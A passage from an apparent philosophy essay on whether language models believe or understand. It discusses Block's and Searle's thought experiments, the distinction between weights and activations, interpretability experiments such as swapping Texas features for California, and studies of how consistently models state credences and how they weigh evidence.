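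Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he is using each one's moves against the other. But the machine does more than pass messages. A two-way radio gives sensible replies because someone at the other end hears the questions. The people who wrote the machine's replies never hear the judge, so the machine itself has the capacity to answer her, which is all the behaviourist's definition requires.

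Nobody could build it. Block takes a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation has a hundred of them, the number of possible sequences is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely possible counterexample is enough. They could add that an intelligent system must produce its answers without such an explosion in the number of possibilities it has to search. But then they would be setting a condition on how the system works inside, and he would have won.

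Block calls his conclusion "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. His argument rules out one kind of processing and leaves many others open. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours, and he thinks it would be crude prejudice to deny that they are intelligent. He also allows that a program could think. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own.

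In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) replies that the table could be generated automatically instead of by people writing down clever answers. If scientists had a working computer model of a mind, an automatic procedure could work out in advance what the model would say in every possible conversation and store the results in a table. The table would be an "optimized" version of the model, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too. He thinks we find the machine stupid because we look at the simple program that searches the table and ignore the table itself.

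This is a good reply to Block's claim that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers, because in McDermott's version nobody composes the answers. It is less convincing as a defence of the machine's understanding. If the procedure ran the model through every conversation, a great deal of thinking may have gone into the table, but it would have happened before the judge sat down, and nearly all of it would have been about remarks she never made. When she tells a joke, the machine only looks up a line, and it is hard to see what would count as its getting the joke. The machine has all the readiness it needs for an hour's conversation, but "It is following what I say" still seems false of it.

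A language model cannot be a table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts a hundred tokens long, and even a trillion weights could not store a separate reply to each. But the model could have memorised answers to many common questions. Block himself points out that a much smaller table combined with some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, because people get bored and misread things.

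### Searle's room

Block mentions that a person could memorise replies in Chinese while understanding only English. John Searle had published a more ambitious such example in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He was responding to claims that programs that answered questions about short stories understood the stories. In one such story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program might answer that he did not, although the story doesn't say so.

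Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He checks the shapes of the symbols against the rulebook and passes out the symbols it specifies. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of them mean. He does everything a computer would do if it ran the rulebook as a program, so he concludes that running the program is not enough for a computer to understand Chinese either.

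The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Similarly, a single brain cell doesn't understand English, but the person does. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and does all the work in his head, outdoors. Searle argued that the man would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

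If someone asks the man in Searle's example in Chinese why the customer stormed out, he will give a good answer about the hamburger, but if they ask him in English, he won't know that there was a hamburger. His two sets of dispositions are so separate that a defender of the systems reply can say that he now has two minds, and that the English-speaking one cannot report what the other understands. Searle found this absurd, and many readers agree with him. But his example shows only that the man who follows the rules doesn't understand Chinese, which is compatible with the systems reply.

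The man would also fail Ryle's test for John Doe, who can translate a newspaper into his own language and act appropriately on what he reads. If someone passes in a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire, the man will pass out an alarmed reply but make no attempt to leave. The thought experiment is therefore an objection to the view that the ability to answer in Chinese is enough for understanding Chinese, but not to the view that understanding requires the wider range of abilities Ryle had in mind.

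Searle considered putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs. He replied that the man inside would just receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera. Block extends his own example similarly, to a robot whose table covers every sequence of signals its senses could receive. This robot would leave the burning building too, so adding more behaviour does not answer Block.

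If Searle's argument works, understanding a language requires something beyond the disposition to use it as a speaker would, and running a program does not supply what is missing. The example does not show what the missing element is. Searle thought it was some causal power of the brain, while others have suggested consciousness or the right connections to the things words are about.

If Block is right, we need to find out how a language model that converses well produces its answers, because that could count for or against its understanding them. If Searle is right, no discovery about the model's program could show that the model understands, because a man who knew no Chinese could follow the same steps by hand.

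## What happens and what persists in a language model

Block gives us a reason to look inside a language model that converses well. But a large model contains many billions of numbers, and before we can look for a belief among them, we need to know which could amount to an event and which to a lasting state. Goldstein and Levinstein propose in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the weights store a model's dispositional representations, by which they mean standing ones, and that occurrent representations appear in the activations when someone gives the model a prompt.

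The proposal fits the ordinary case well. H. H. Price kept his belief about the founding of Rome while he slept, and a model keeps its weights while nobody is using it. If someone asks the model when Rome was founded, it computes activations that lead to the answer, much as the date might have come to Price's mind when he was asked.

The weights don't contain the date the way a notebook would, though. In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues traced facts to particular layers of a model and changed some of the weights there. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the question. A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other layers often changed a fact just as well. So it is safer to say that the weights dispose a model to compute certain activations when a subject comes up than to say that each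 fact is stored in a particular place.

### Whether a trained model can revise a belief

Goldstein and Levinstein use their division to answer an argument that trained models cannot believe anything. The argument starts from Grace Helton's claim, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, that a mental state is a belief only if it can be rationally revised in response to any available and sufficiently strong evidence against it. She reasons that rationality requires us to revise our beliefs when we have such evidence, and that it cannot require what we are unable to do. A state that nothing could revise might instead be an assumption or a pretence.

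Helton requires only that people have the capacity to revise their beliefs, which is compatible with their often forming beliefs on poor evidence and clinging to them. A mother who is too upset to consider the evidence against her son may still have that capacity, just as a glass wrapped in padding is still fragile.

Helton does exclude some changes of mind. Suppose a man believes that there are no extra-terrestrials. He reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured one, falls off his chair in shock, bangs his head, and loses the belief as a result. The evidence caused him to lose the belief it counted against, but he did not revise it rationally. This is a case of deviant causation, like that of Davidson's climber.

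A sceptic about language models can now argue as follows:

1. A system has a belief only if it can revise that belief in response to strong evidence against it.
2. After training, a model's weights are fixed, so it can no longer revise anything.
3. Therefore a trained model has no beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein reject the second step, because models adapt to what is in their context. A model often does better on a question about Marie Curie's nationality if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. They also cite Xie and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 improved with further examples much as an ideal reasoner would when trying to work out what the examples had in common.

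These examples don't quite answer the argument. Einstein's nationality only helps to show what sort of answer the user wants, and is not evidence against anything the model might have held about Marie Curie. A correction is a better example. Suppose a user asks when a museum opens and the model says nine. The user then pastes in a notice from the museum saying it has opened at ten since March. The model now says ten and plans the rest of the day around that time.

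In a new conversation the model will say nine again. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this but reply that people also forget things. They suggest that, even if Helton is right, models could have occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones. The weights would then hold representations that guide what the model says but never respond to evidence.

The comparison with forgetting only partly fits, because a person who forgets a new opening time doesn't usually return to the old one without hesitation. The model is more like Ben, who read that the bridge was closed and drove towards it the next morning.

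Developers could also fine-tune the model on the museum's notice until it said ten in every conversation. It is hard to say whether that would count as revising a belief. Helton applies her requirement to both standing states and passing judgments, and for machines she would hold fixed the mechanisms of machine psychology. A defender of the model could count training among those mechanisms. An opponent could reply that fine-tuning is more like the bang on the head, since developers could use the same procedure to make the model say that the museum opens at three in the morning. Helton also requires that the subject who revises the belief be the one who held it, and it is not obvious that the fine-tuned model is the same subject as the original.

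### What the context holds

The museum example also poses a problem for the division between weights and activations. Suppose that after pasting in the notice, the user chats about lunch for ten pages. The model would still answer ten if he asked about the museum. This readiness can't come from the weights alone, since the model answers nine in other conversations with the same weights. The model also need not be computing anything about the museum while it discusses lunch. The readiness looks just like Harry's standing belief about plaid ties, except that it is limited to one conversation.

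A language model computes activations for each token in turn, and a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one token draw on activations from earlier tokens. To save time, the program usually stores the numbers that attention needs in a key-value cache. When the user asks when they should set out, the model can use numbers that it first computed at the word "ten", thousands of tokens earlier. The program could rebuild a lost cache, apart from small rounding differences, by running the same weights over the same text.

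The stored numbers are activations, but for most of the conversation they are doing nothing, or nothing that bears on the museum. If Bartlett is right that occurrent states are active states, they are not occurrent during the talk about lunch. They become part of something occurrent when a later computation uses them. So there are at least three things to distinguish:

| | How long it lasts | Where it has an effect |
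|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until further training | Every conversation with the model |
| Context and stored activations | While the text stays in the context | One conversation |
| Activations the model is now computing | A fraction of a second | One step of one conversation, and later steps that draw on it |

The notes that language agents save don't need a row of their own, because they reach the model as part of its context.

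The context also affects what we count as a single occurrence. The computation for one token passes through a fixed number of layers and then stops. In a long calculation, a model may write down an intermediate result and use it when computing later tokens. Someone doing long division on paper does much the same. We would say she was working out the answer throughout, even though some steps are on the page rather than in her head. Similarly, "the model is working out the answer" may describe several hundred computations together with the text that connects them.

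### Swapping Texas for California

An activation is a number in a long list, and nobody can tell what it represents by looking at it, so researchers often train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from a model's activations. In one experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Their probes predicted from the activations whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

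This does not yet show that the model uses a representation of the board, because a probe might find the list of moves in the activations and compute the board from it. So the researchers edited the activations to match a board with one piece changed. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applied the same idea to one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person might first think that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might do something similar, or it might have learned to say "Austin" whenever "Dallas" and "capital" occur together. The researchers proceeded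 as follows:

1. They trained a second network to describe the model's activations in terms of "features", which are patterns that are each active on only a small share of texts. They labelled the features by looking at those texts. One group was active on text about Texas.
2. They traced how features affected one another as the model processed the prompt. The features for Dallas increased the activity of the Texas features. These combined with features that promote naming a capital, and together they promoted "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed Texas.
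3. They gave the model a similar prompt about Oakland, and recorded which features for California were active.
4. They ran the prompt about Dallas again, but suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model continued with "Sacramento".

When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for Georgia, the model said "Atlanta". They also tried places that are not American states, and for some of these they had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

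Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Texas, so the experiment is evidence of an event between the two that we could not find by reading the conversation. It is also evidence about the link between that event and the answer, which is usually the hardest part of a mixed statement to test. The teacher can't swap "moon" and "sun" in the girl's thoughts, as he can on her page, and see how her answer changes.

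The evidence that these features represent "Texas" concerns what happens in circumstances other than the original run. The researchers chose the label because the features are active on other texts about Texas, and the swap supports it because replacing the features changes the capital to match. If the swap had produced random words or left "Austin" in place, there would have been much less reason to say that the model had identified the state. The features were active in the original run regardless of what anyone did next, but to say that they represented the state as Texas is to say something about what would have happened if they had been different.

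Experiments of this kind also face the difficulties that finks and masks raise for dispositions. A strong enough push on the California features might open a route to "Sacramento" that the model never uses otherwise, much as touching Martin's wire makes it live. This risk deserves to be taken seriously because the researchers had to push harder for some foreign places. The direct path from Dallas to "Austin" creates the opposite risk. If someone removed the Texas features and the model still output "Austin", those features might still have contributed to the original answer, with the direct path compensating for their removal. Researchers can reduce both risks by making small changes and checking whether the features in between respond as expected.

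We also can't assume that models usually work in steps this clear. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What a model is ready to say

Another group at Anthropic, including Gurnee, Sofroniew and Lindsey, set out to find a whole class of such events. They published the results in July 2026 as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method takes its name from the Jacobian, which is a table in mathematics that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the "Jacobian lens" measures the effect of an activation on what the model eventually outputs, averaged over many contexts. For a pattern of activation *a* and a word *w*, the idea is roughly this:

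score(a, w) = average over contexts of (change in the model's tendency to say w ÷ small change in a)

When a pattern with a high score for "France" is active, the model is "poised to verbalize" France. The researchers call the set of such patterns the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

"Poised to verbalize" describes both a current event and a readiness, as Ryle's heed words do. The pattern is active now, but it belongs to the J-space because of what it tends to lead to in other contexts. A model may be poised to say "France" without ever saying it.

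Because the score is an average, it doesn't show that the pattern affects the model in a particular conversation. Showing that requires experiments like the one with Texas. Anthropic reports that patterns in the J-space causally affect performance on tasks that need them, and that once "France" is active there, the model can give the country's capital, currency or continent. This is better evidence that the model has represented France than a pattern that only ever led to "Paris" would be, since anyone who is thinking of France can use that thought in many ways.

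The researchers also prevented Claude from using its J-space. It still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". So a model may correctly name the capital of France without any occurrence of the kind the researchers were looking for. A fluent answer doesn't show that the model represented the subject in a form it could use for other purposes.

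The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of human consciousness, which holds that we are conscious of whatever the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop that theory and wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation. They had discussed the work with Lindsey over several rounds, and Anthropic's researchers revised their report partly in response, so the commentary is not fully independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that Anthropic's work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

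### Starting again from the same state

A researcher can save a conversation with a language model at any point and continue it in a hundred different ways, each starting from the same state and none affecting the others. If the conversation is about the tides, one continuation can ask why there are two high tides a day, another can ask for a paraphrase, and another can contain a sentence with "moon" and "sun" swapped. We can't similarly return Ryle's careful driver to the moment before the lorry braked and send a child into the road instead. Nor can we ask a pupil several questions without affecting her later answers, because each question gives her a hint about the next, and by the third she knows that the teacher is testing her.

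For each continuation *c*, the researcher can also compute

P(answer | context + c, weights)

without relying on the one answer that the program happens to print. This matters because, as with "Trenton" and "Newark", a model may give different answers from the same state.

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that we have "perfect internal access" to language models, and expect this to help representationalists in particular. But it also helps dispositionalists, because we can test a far wider range of responses in a model than in a person by running it repeatedly from a saved state. For example, researchers can check whether the answers in different branches from that state express one belief.

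It doesn't solve the problem about Mary, because a question may still bring about the state it was meant to detect. But a researcher can put the same question to the same model without the page about the tides. If the model answers just as well, its good answer with the page is little evidence that it was using the page. She could also combine the two methods by replacing "Texas" with "California" in a saved state and then asking in separate branches for the capital, the largest city and the neighbouring states. If all the answers changed to fit California, that would be evidence that one event supported all of them.

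No set of branches covers every circumstance that a disposition covers. The results also describe what this model would do after this conversation, and may not hold for the same model after a different conversation.

### What has the disposition

When a chatbot says that the museum opens at ten, what, if anything, believes this? David Chalmers takes up this question in a paper that begins with the many emails he receives from people who think a new AI has emerged from their conversations. They often give it a name, such as "Aura", and say that it has beliefs and projects of its own.

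In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to avoid having to settle whether such systems really believe anything. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, given a suitable method of interpretation. Interpretivists think that this is all there is to belief, but Chalmers offers it only as the definition of a new term. The term serves much the same purpose as Schwitzgebel's belief*.

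Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers as saying that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has quasi-beliefs about the shape of a flat. Congdon objects that even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about its user, so we learn little about what is special in newer systems by applying the term to them. But this interpretation of ELIZA soon fails when we test it, because the program does almost nothing with what the user tells it. We can distinguish ELIZA from newer systems by asking how wide a range of circumstances a quasi-belief prepares each system for.

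Chalmers then considers four things we might be talking to:

- The model itself: Chalmers rejects this because the weights are only numbers, and numbers don't compute anything unless a machine runs them.
- The hardware: the company's computers handle many users at once and may pass one conversation from machine to machine.
- A running copy of the model, which several machines may implement over time: this fails because a service can switch to a different model partway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
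- A thread: this is a series of computing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the step before. Chalmers prefers this answer.

He thinks a thread is real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is real, and which we can put items into, even though it depends on computers around the world.

Chalmers's argument against the weights is good if we want to know what is carrying on the conversation, but weaker if we want to know what has a disposition. Sugar needs water to dissolve, but the sugar is still what is soluble. One could reply that a file of weights is more like a musical score, which makes no sound and isn't disposed to make any. In that case the disposition belongs to any computer that has loaded the file.

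The choice between these candidates also depends on the ascription. To find out whether a disposition is present, we hold some things fixed and vary others. To test whether a model knows French, we hold the weights fixed and try many different conversations. To test whether it thinks the museum opens at ten, we must also hold the conversation so far fixed and vary only what comes next. So we should not expect both states to have the same bearer.

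It is harder to say what persists when a conversation passes from one model to another. The new model receives the text but not the old model's activations. If the old model had worked out that Dallas is in Texas without writing it down, the new one has to work it out again from its own weights, and may fail. A disposition survives the change only if both models respond to the text in similar ways.

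Congdon suggests an extreme version in which two models take turns producing one token each. He expects the result to be coherent, though he hasn't tried it, and concludes that if threads exist at all, they last no longer than a token. This doesn't follow, because if both models would give the same answers about the museum at every point, the readiness to give those answers lasts, whichever model produces the next token.

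Congdon also objects that a single instruction can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. If the user tells it to play a villain, it immediately says the opposite of what it said before. Goldstein and Levinstein think such instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. They reply that each session may produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess has no interest in the poetry another was writing yesterday. Alternatively, they suggest, the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe.

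A language model can also play characters. Suppose a user asks for a story in which Ann thinks the ice is thin and Bob thinks it is safe. The model is ready to write both Ann's warnings and Bob's jokes about them, so its readiness to write either does not show what it believes about the ice. We can only say what Ann and Bob believe. In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose that we describe chatbots in general as playing characters, which would let us keep using words like "believes" without applying them literally to the model.

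But a person can also play a villain and then stop. If the user interrupts the story to ask whether it is really safe to walk on the ice, the model may use the thaw he mentioned earlier to answer. If it would do this at any point in the story, its readiness to do so lasted through both characters' speeches. If it instead answers as whichever character spoke last would, we have much less reason to attribute a belief to anything beyond that character.

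The reply to Helton also depends on what has the belief. If the subject is the model in one conversation, the pasted notice changes that subject's own belief. The new belief lasts while the user talks about lunch, and another notice could change it again. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore concede too much when they allow that models may have only occurrent beliefs. A model in a conversation can have a state that is both standing and open to revision, although that state may fail to be a belief for other reasons.

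### "It only predicts the next token"

Many people think it is pointless to ascribe beliefs to a language model, because it only predicts the next token. Shanahan gives a careful version of this objection in "Talking About Large Language Models" (2024). He argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He is discussing the model by itself, and allows that words such as "knows" may be more appropriate for larger systems that can consult the world outside the text.

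Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a system might represent the world as a means of predicting words. For example, representing some physics would help it predict the next word of a physics textbook. They add that human thought also depends heavily on learning statistical patterns.

I think Ryle's bird suggests a further reply, though neither he nor Goldstein and Levinstein make it. Someone who says that a migrating bird is only flying south is right that migrating is not a second activity. But the bird's flying south doesn't show that it isn't migrating, because a migrating bird would do the same. Similarly, a model that understood a question would still answer it by computing probabilities for one token after another, so the fact that a model works this way doesn't show that it doesn't understand.

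We can't conclude that it does, either. A bird escaping from a hawk may also fly south, and a model repeating a memorised sentence also predicts the next token. The plain description is true either way, so we can't use it to tell which case we have.

Even saying that a model "predicts" goes somewhat beyond describing its arithmetic. The model's computation produces a list of numbers, and calling that list a prediction connects it with the text the model learned from and with the tokens that would be likely to follow in other contexts. Someone who accepts that description can't object to "it has worked out that the state is Texas" merely because it also goes beyond the arithmetic, and would have to show that the evidence for it is poor.

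Unlike a complete film of the bird, which shows only a bird flying south, a record of a model's activations shows much more than the words it prints. One model might have memorised "Austin" as the continuation of the prompt about Dallas, while another reaches it by way of Texas. Both would predict the same token with the same probability. But if we replaced the features for Texas with those for California, only the second model would output "Sacramento".

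## Experiments on whether a model's answers express one belief

Suppose a language model reads a patient's details and puts the chance of kidney disease at 30 per cent. If that answer expresses a belief, it should also show in the model's other answers about the patient. For example, the model should recommend a test that is worth doing whenever the chance is above 20 per cent, and it should refuse an even bet that the patient has the disease. We can infer little about whether it would do either from the 30 per cent estimate alone.

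Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models' answers fit together in this way. Like interpretivists, they are interested in prediction, and they ask whether someone who attributes a degree of belief to a model can predict its answers to questions she has not yet asked it.

### Sixteen questions and one number

The researchers used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical cases, a model read a short profile of a patient from an American health survey and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the game cases, it read part of a transcript of Werewolf, whose players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and had to judge whether a particular player was one. The remaining cases described social science experiments, and the model had to judge whether one group of subjects would score higher on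 average than another.

For each case they asked sixteen questions, each in a separate prompt that told the model to reason before answering:

- One question asked for a probability as a number.
- Two asked for a rougher judgment, either on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" or by choosing one of five ranges of probability.
- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
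- Twelve asked for a decision on stated terms. Four of these gave a threshold ("screen if the probability is at least 20 per cent"), four offered a bet, and four said how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

If a bet wins *r* points when the patient has the disease and loses one point when he doesn't, it is worth taking only if the chance of disease is above 1/(r + 1). So a bet that wins four points calls for the same decision as a threshold of 20 per cent, or as being told that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

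Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For the yes-or-no questions, they connect it with the answers as follows:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means that the model answers yes, and logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). The researchers estimate α and β for each question from the model's answers. They require β to be positive, so a higher z always makes yes more likely.

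Suppose, using invented figures, that α is 4.16 and β is 3 for the question with the 20 per cent threshold. If z is 0.3, logit(z) is −0.85 and the right-hand side is 4.16 − 2.54 = 1.62, which corresponds to an 83 per cent probability that the model recommends screening. If z is 0.1, the probability is 8 per cent. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 0.2, the threshold in the question, so on these figures it follows the instruction, though with some noise. A larger β would make the switch from no to yes more abrupt.

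The test then has three steps:

1. Use some of the cases to estimate how each answer depends on z.
2. For a new case, estimate z from some of the model's answers, such as its three judgments of probability.
3. Use that z to predict the other answers, such as the thirteen decisions, and compare the predictions with what the model said.

Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest of the nine models were highly predictable. For these models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions for any model, which is some evidence that one number is enough.

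For the best models, the probability that a model stated when asked predicted its decisions nearly as well as all its other answers together, with over 90 per cent of the predictive success. In weaker models, the stated probability predicted decisions less well.

### Bets, thresholds and costs

One number could predict many of a model's answers without being a degree of belief. If a model said yes to every question about an old patient and no to every question about a young one, the patient's age would predict all its answers. A believer's answers should also depend on the question. Someone who thinks the chance of disease is 15 per cent should screen the patient if the threshold for screening is 10 per cent, but not if it is 20 per cent.

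Smolin and Wilder have a stricter test that bears on this. They replaced the separate α and β for each question with a single pair, and put the stated threshold τ into the formula:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They then estimated α and β from answers to two of the three ways of stating the terms, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted the answers to the third, such as bets. They did the same with domains, using two to predict answers in the third. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate even when both the domain and the way of asking were new, explaining roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions became considerably worse.

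The weaker models often responded differently to questions that call for the same decision. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. They may still have had a belief about the patient, just as a person who dislikes gambling may refuse a good bet on something she is fairly sure of. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may also have degrees of belief, but not hold them as probabilities that they compare with a stated threshold.

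### The same model on different occasions

Each question came in a separate prompt, so the sixteen answers about a patient came from sixteen instances of the model. We can infer from their agreement what the model tends to conclude about him when it reads his profile, but not whether one instance might come to a different view from another.

The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about thirty cases in each domain, five times per case, without giving a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

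So two instances of one model can read the same game of Werewolf and end up with different degrees of suspicion, though they usually still have something in common. When Smolin and Wilder estimated z from answers given after one piece of reasoning, they could predict answers given after a different piece better than chance, but usually less well than answers given after the same piece. This fits the view that "the model believes that Jamie is a werewolf" may be a claim about the weights or about one conversation, and that the two claims need different tests.

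In every case the model makes a single decision on a yes-or-no matter, so the results may not carry over to longer tasks. The model also had no view about Jamie before it read the transcript, and it reasoned about him afresh for each question. In Audi's terms, the experiment is therefore better evidence of a disposition to form a belief than of a belief that was already there. Smolin and Wilder make no claim about the model's inner states, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The results should carry more weight for a dispositionalist than for a representationalist.

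### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Smolin and Wilder gave their models no new evidence about a case once they had answered. But part of believing something to a certain degree is being ready to change one's mind by a suitable amount. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, build this readiness into their account of credence, or strength of belief. They take the model's credence in a proposition p from how likely it is to say yes or no when asked whether p is the case:

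cr(p) = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

If a model would say yes (or "sure" or "indeed") with probability 0.6, say no with probability 0.2, and otherwise evade the question, its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues add that the closer a credence is to 1, the harder the belief is to give up in light of new evidence.

That does not follow. Suppose you know nothing about a coin except the results of some earlier tosses. If k of n tosses came up heads, and you began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, the chance you should give to heads on the next toss is

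p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Your estimate of a coin's chance of landing heads should be 0.5 whether you have seen one head in two tosses or twenty in forty. If the next toss comes up heads, your estimate should rise to 0.6 in the first case but only to about 0.51 in the second. You started with the same credence in both cases but were readier to revise it in the first.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, who are not the group that studied Othello, measured this readiness in language models. They call the present prediction a belief's content, and the number of new observations that the prediction is worth its weight. They set beliefs about a coin by six routes:

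| Route | What the model receives | Weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The outcomes of the tosses, in order | The number of tosses |
| Summary | The numbers of heads and tails | The number of tosses stated |
| Told rate | A source's report of the probability of heads, with the source's past accuracy | Depends on how reliable the source is |
| Instruction | An order to assume a certain probability | Unlimited, since no evidence should change it |
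| Steering | A record, with a change to the activations that imitates a record with more or fewer heads | The same as for the record |
| Transplant | A record of 8 tosses, with activations copied from the end of a record of 64 | 64 |

To measure the weight, they add the same *m* new tosses to each version of the evidence and ask again. They estimate two quantities. One, *a*, is how much the new answer still depends on the proportion of heads in the old evidence. The other, *S*, is how much it depends on the proportion in the new tosses. The weight is

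w = m · a/S

For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w = 16 × a/S = 64. If a model's answers gave a = 0.5 and S = 0.4, w would be 20, which means the old evidence would count for only as much as 20 tosses, however many the model had seen.

An ideal observer would treat a record of 64 tosses the same as a summary of those tosses. Li and colleagues chose records and summaries that led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models that they ran on their own machines, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In a fifth model, Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved equally far in both cases, but that model gave the summary five times as much weight as the record when the researchers asked a different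 question.

Nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters treated 64 coin tosses as equivalent to between 20 and 53 tosses when given a record of them, and between 9 and 151 when given a summary, depending on the model. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also affected how models weighed the evidence. When Llama-3.1-8B was given a source's report of the coin's bias and asked how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads, sixteen new tosses did not change its estimate. When asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, it gave the same kind of report as much weight as 54 tosses.

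These models, or one of them in two conversations, give the same answer now but differ in what they would say later. Someone who reported "it thinks heads and tails are equally likely" could be right about the present judgment in both conversations. But if she expected the model to respond to new tosses as a person with that much evidence would, she could still be wrong about at least one conversation.

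Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the weight of their evidence anew from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count. In one test, they hid the first 48 outcomes of a 64-outcome record from all the text after the record. Llama-3.1-8B's prediction kept about a third of its content and less than a third of its weight, even though the model had processed the last 16 outcomes with the first 48 visible. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the mistaken total.

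This may explain why Smolin and Wilder found so much agreement among answers while Li and colleagues found so little. Smolin and Wilder's models wrote out their reasoning before every answer, whereas most of the coin experiments required an immediate one. The two studies also used different tasks and some different models. Of three commercial models that Li and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 5.5 (whose reasoning could not be switched off) and Gemini 4 Argon gave a summary and its record each a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

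The steering results bear on experiments like the one that replaced Texas with California. Li and colleagues changed the activations at the end of a record so that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, predicted what they would have predicted after a different record. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the change. At most 12 per cent of it remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24 per cent in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42 and 43 per cent for the effect of a real record. A passage of the same length about a town library did not remove the change, so the loss was due to the new evidence rather than the delay. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different internal design, the change lasted about as well as the effect of a real record. An edit that produces the right answer may therefore not produce the state that normally leads to that answer, and researchers need to add evidence to check whether it has.

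### Facts that researchers implant

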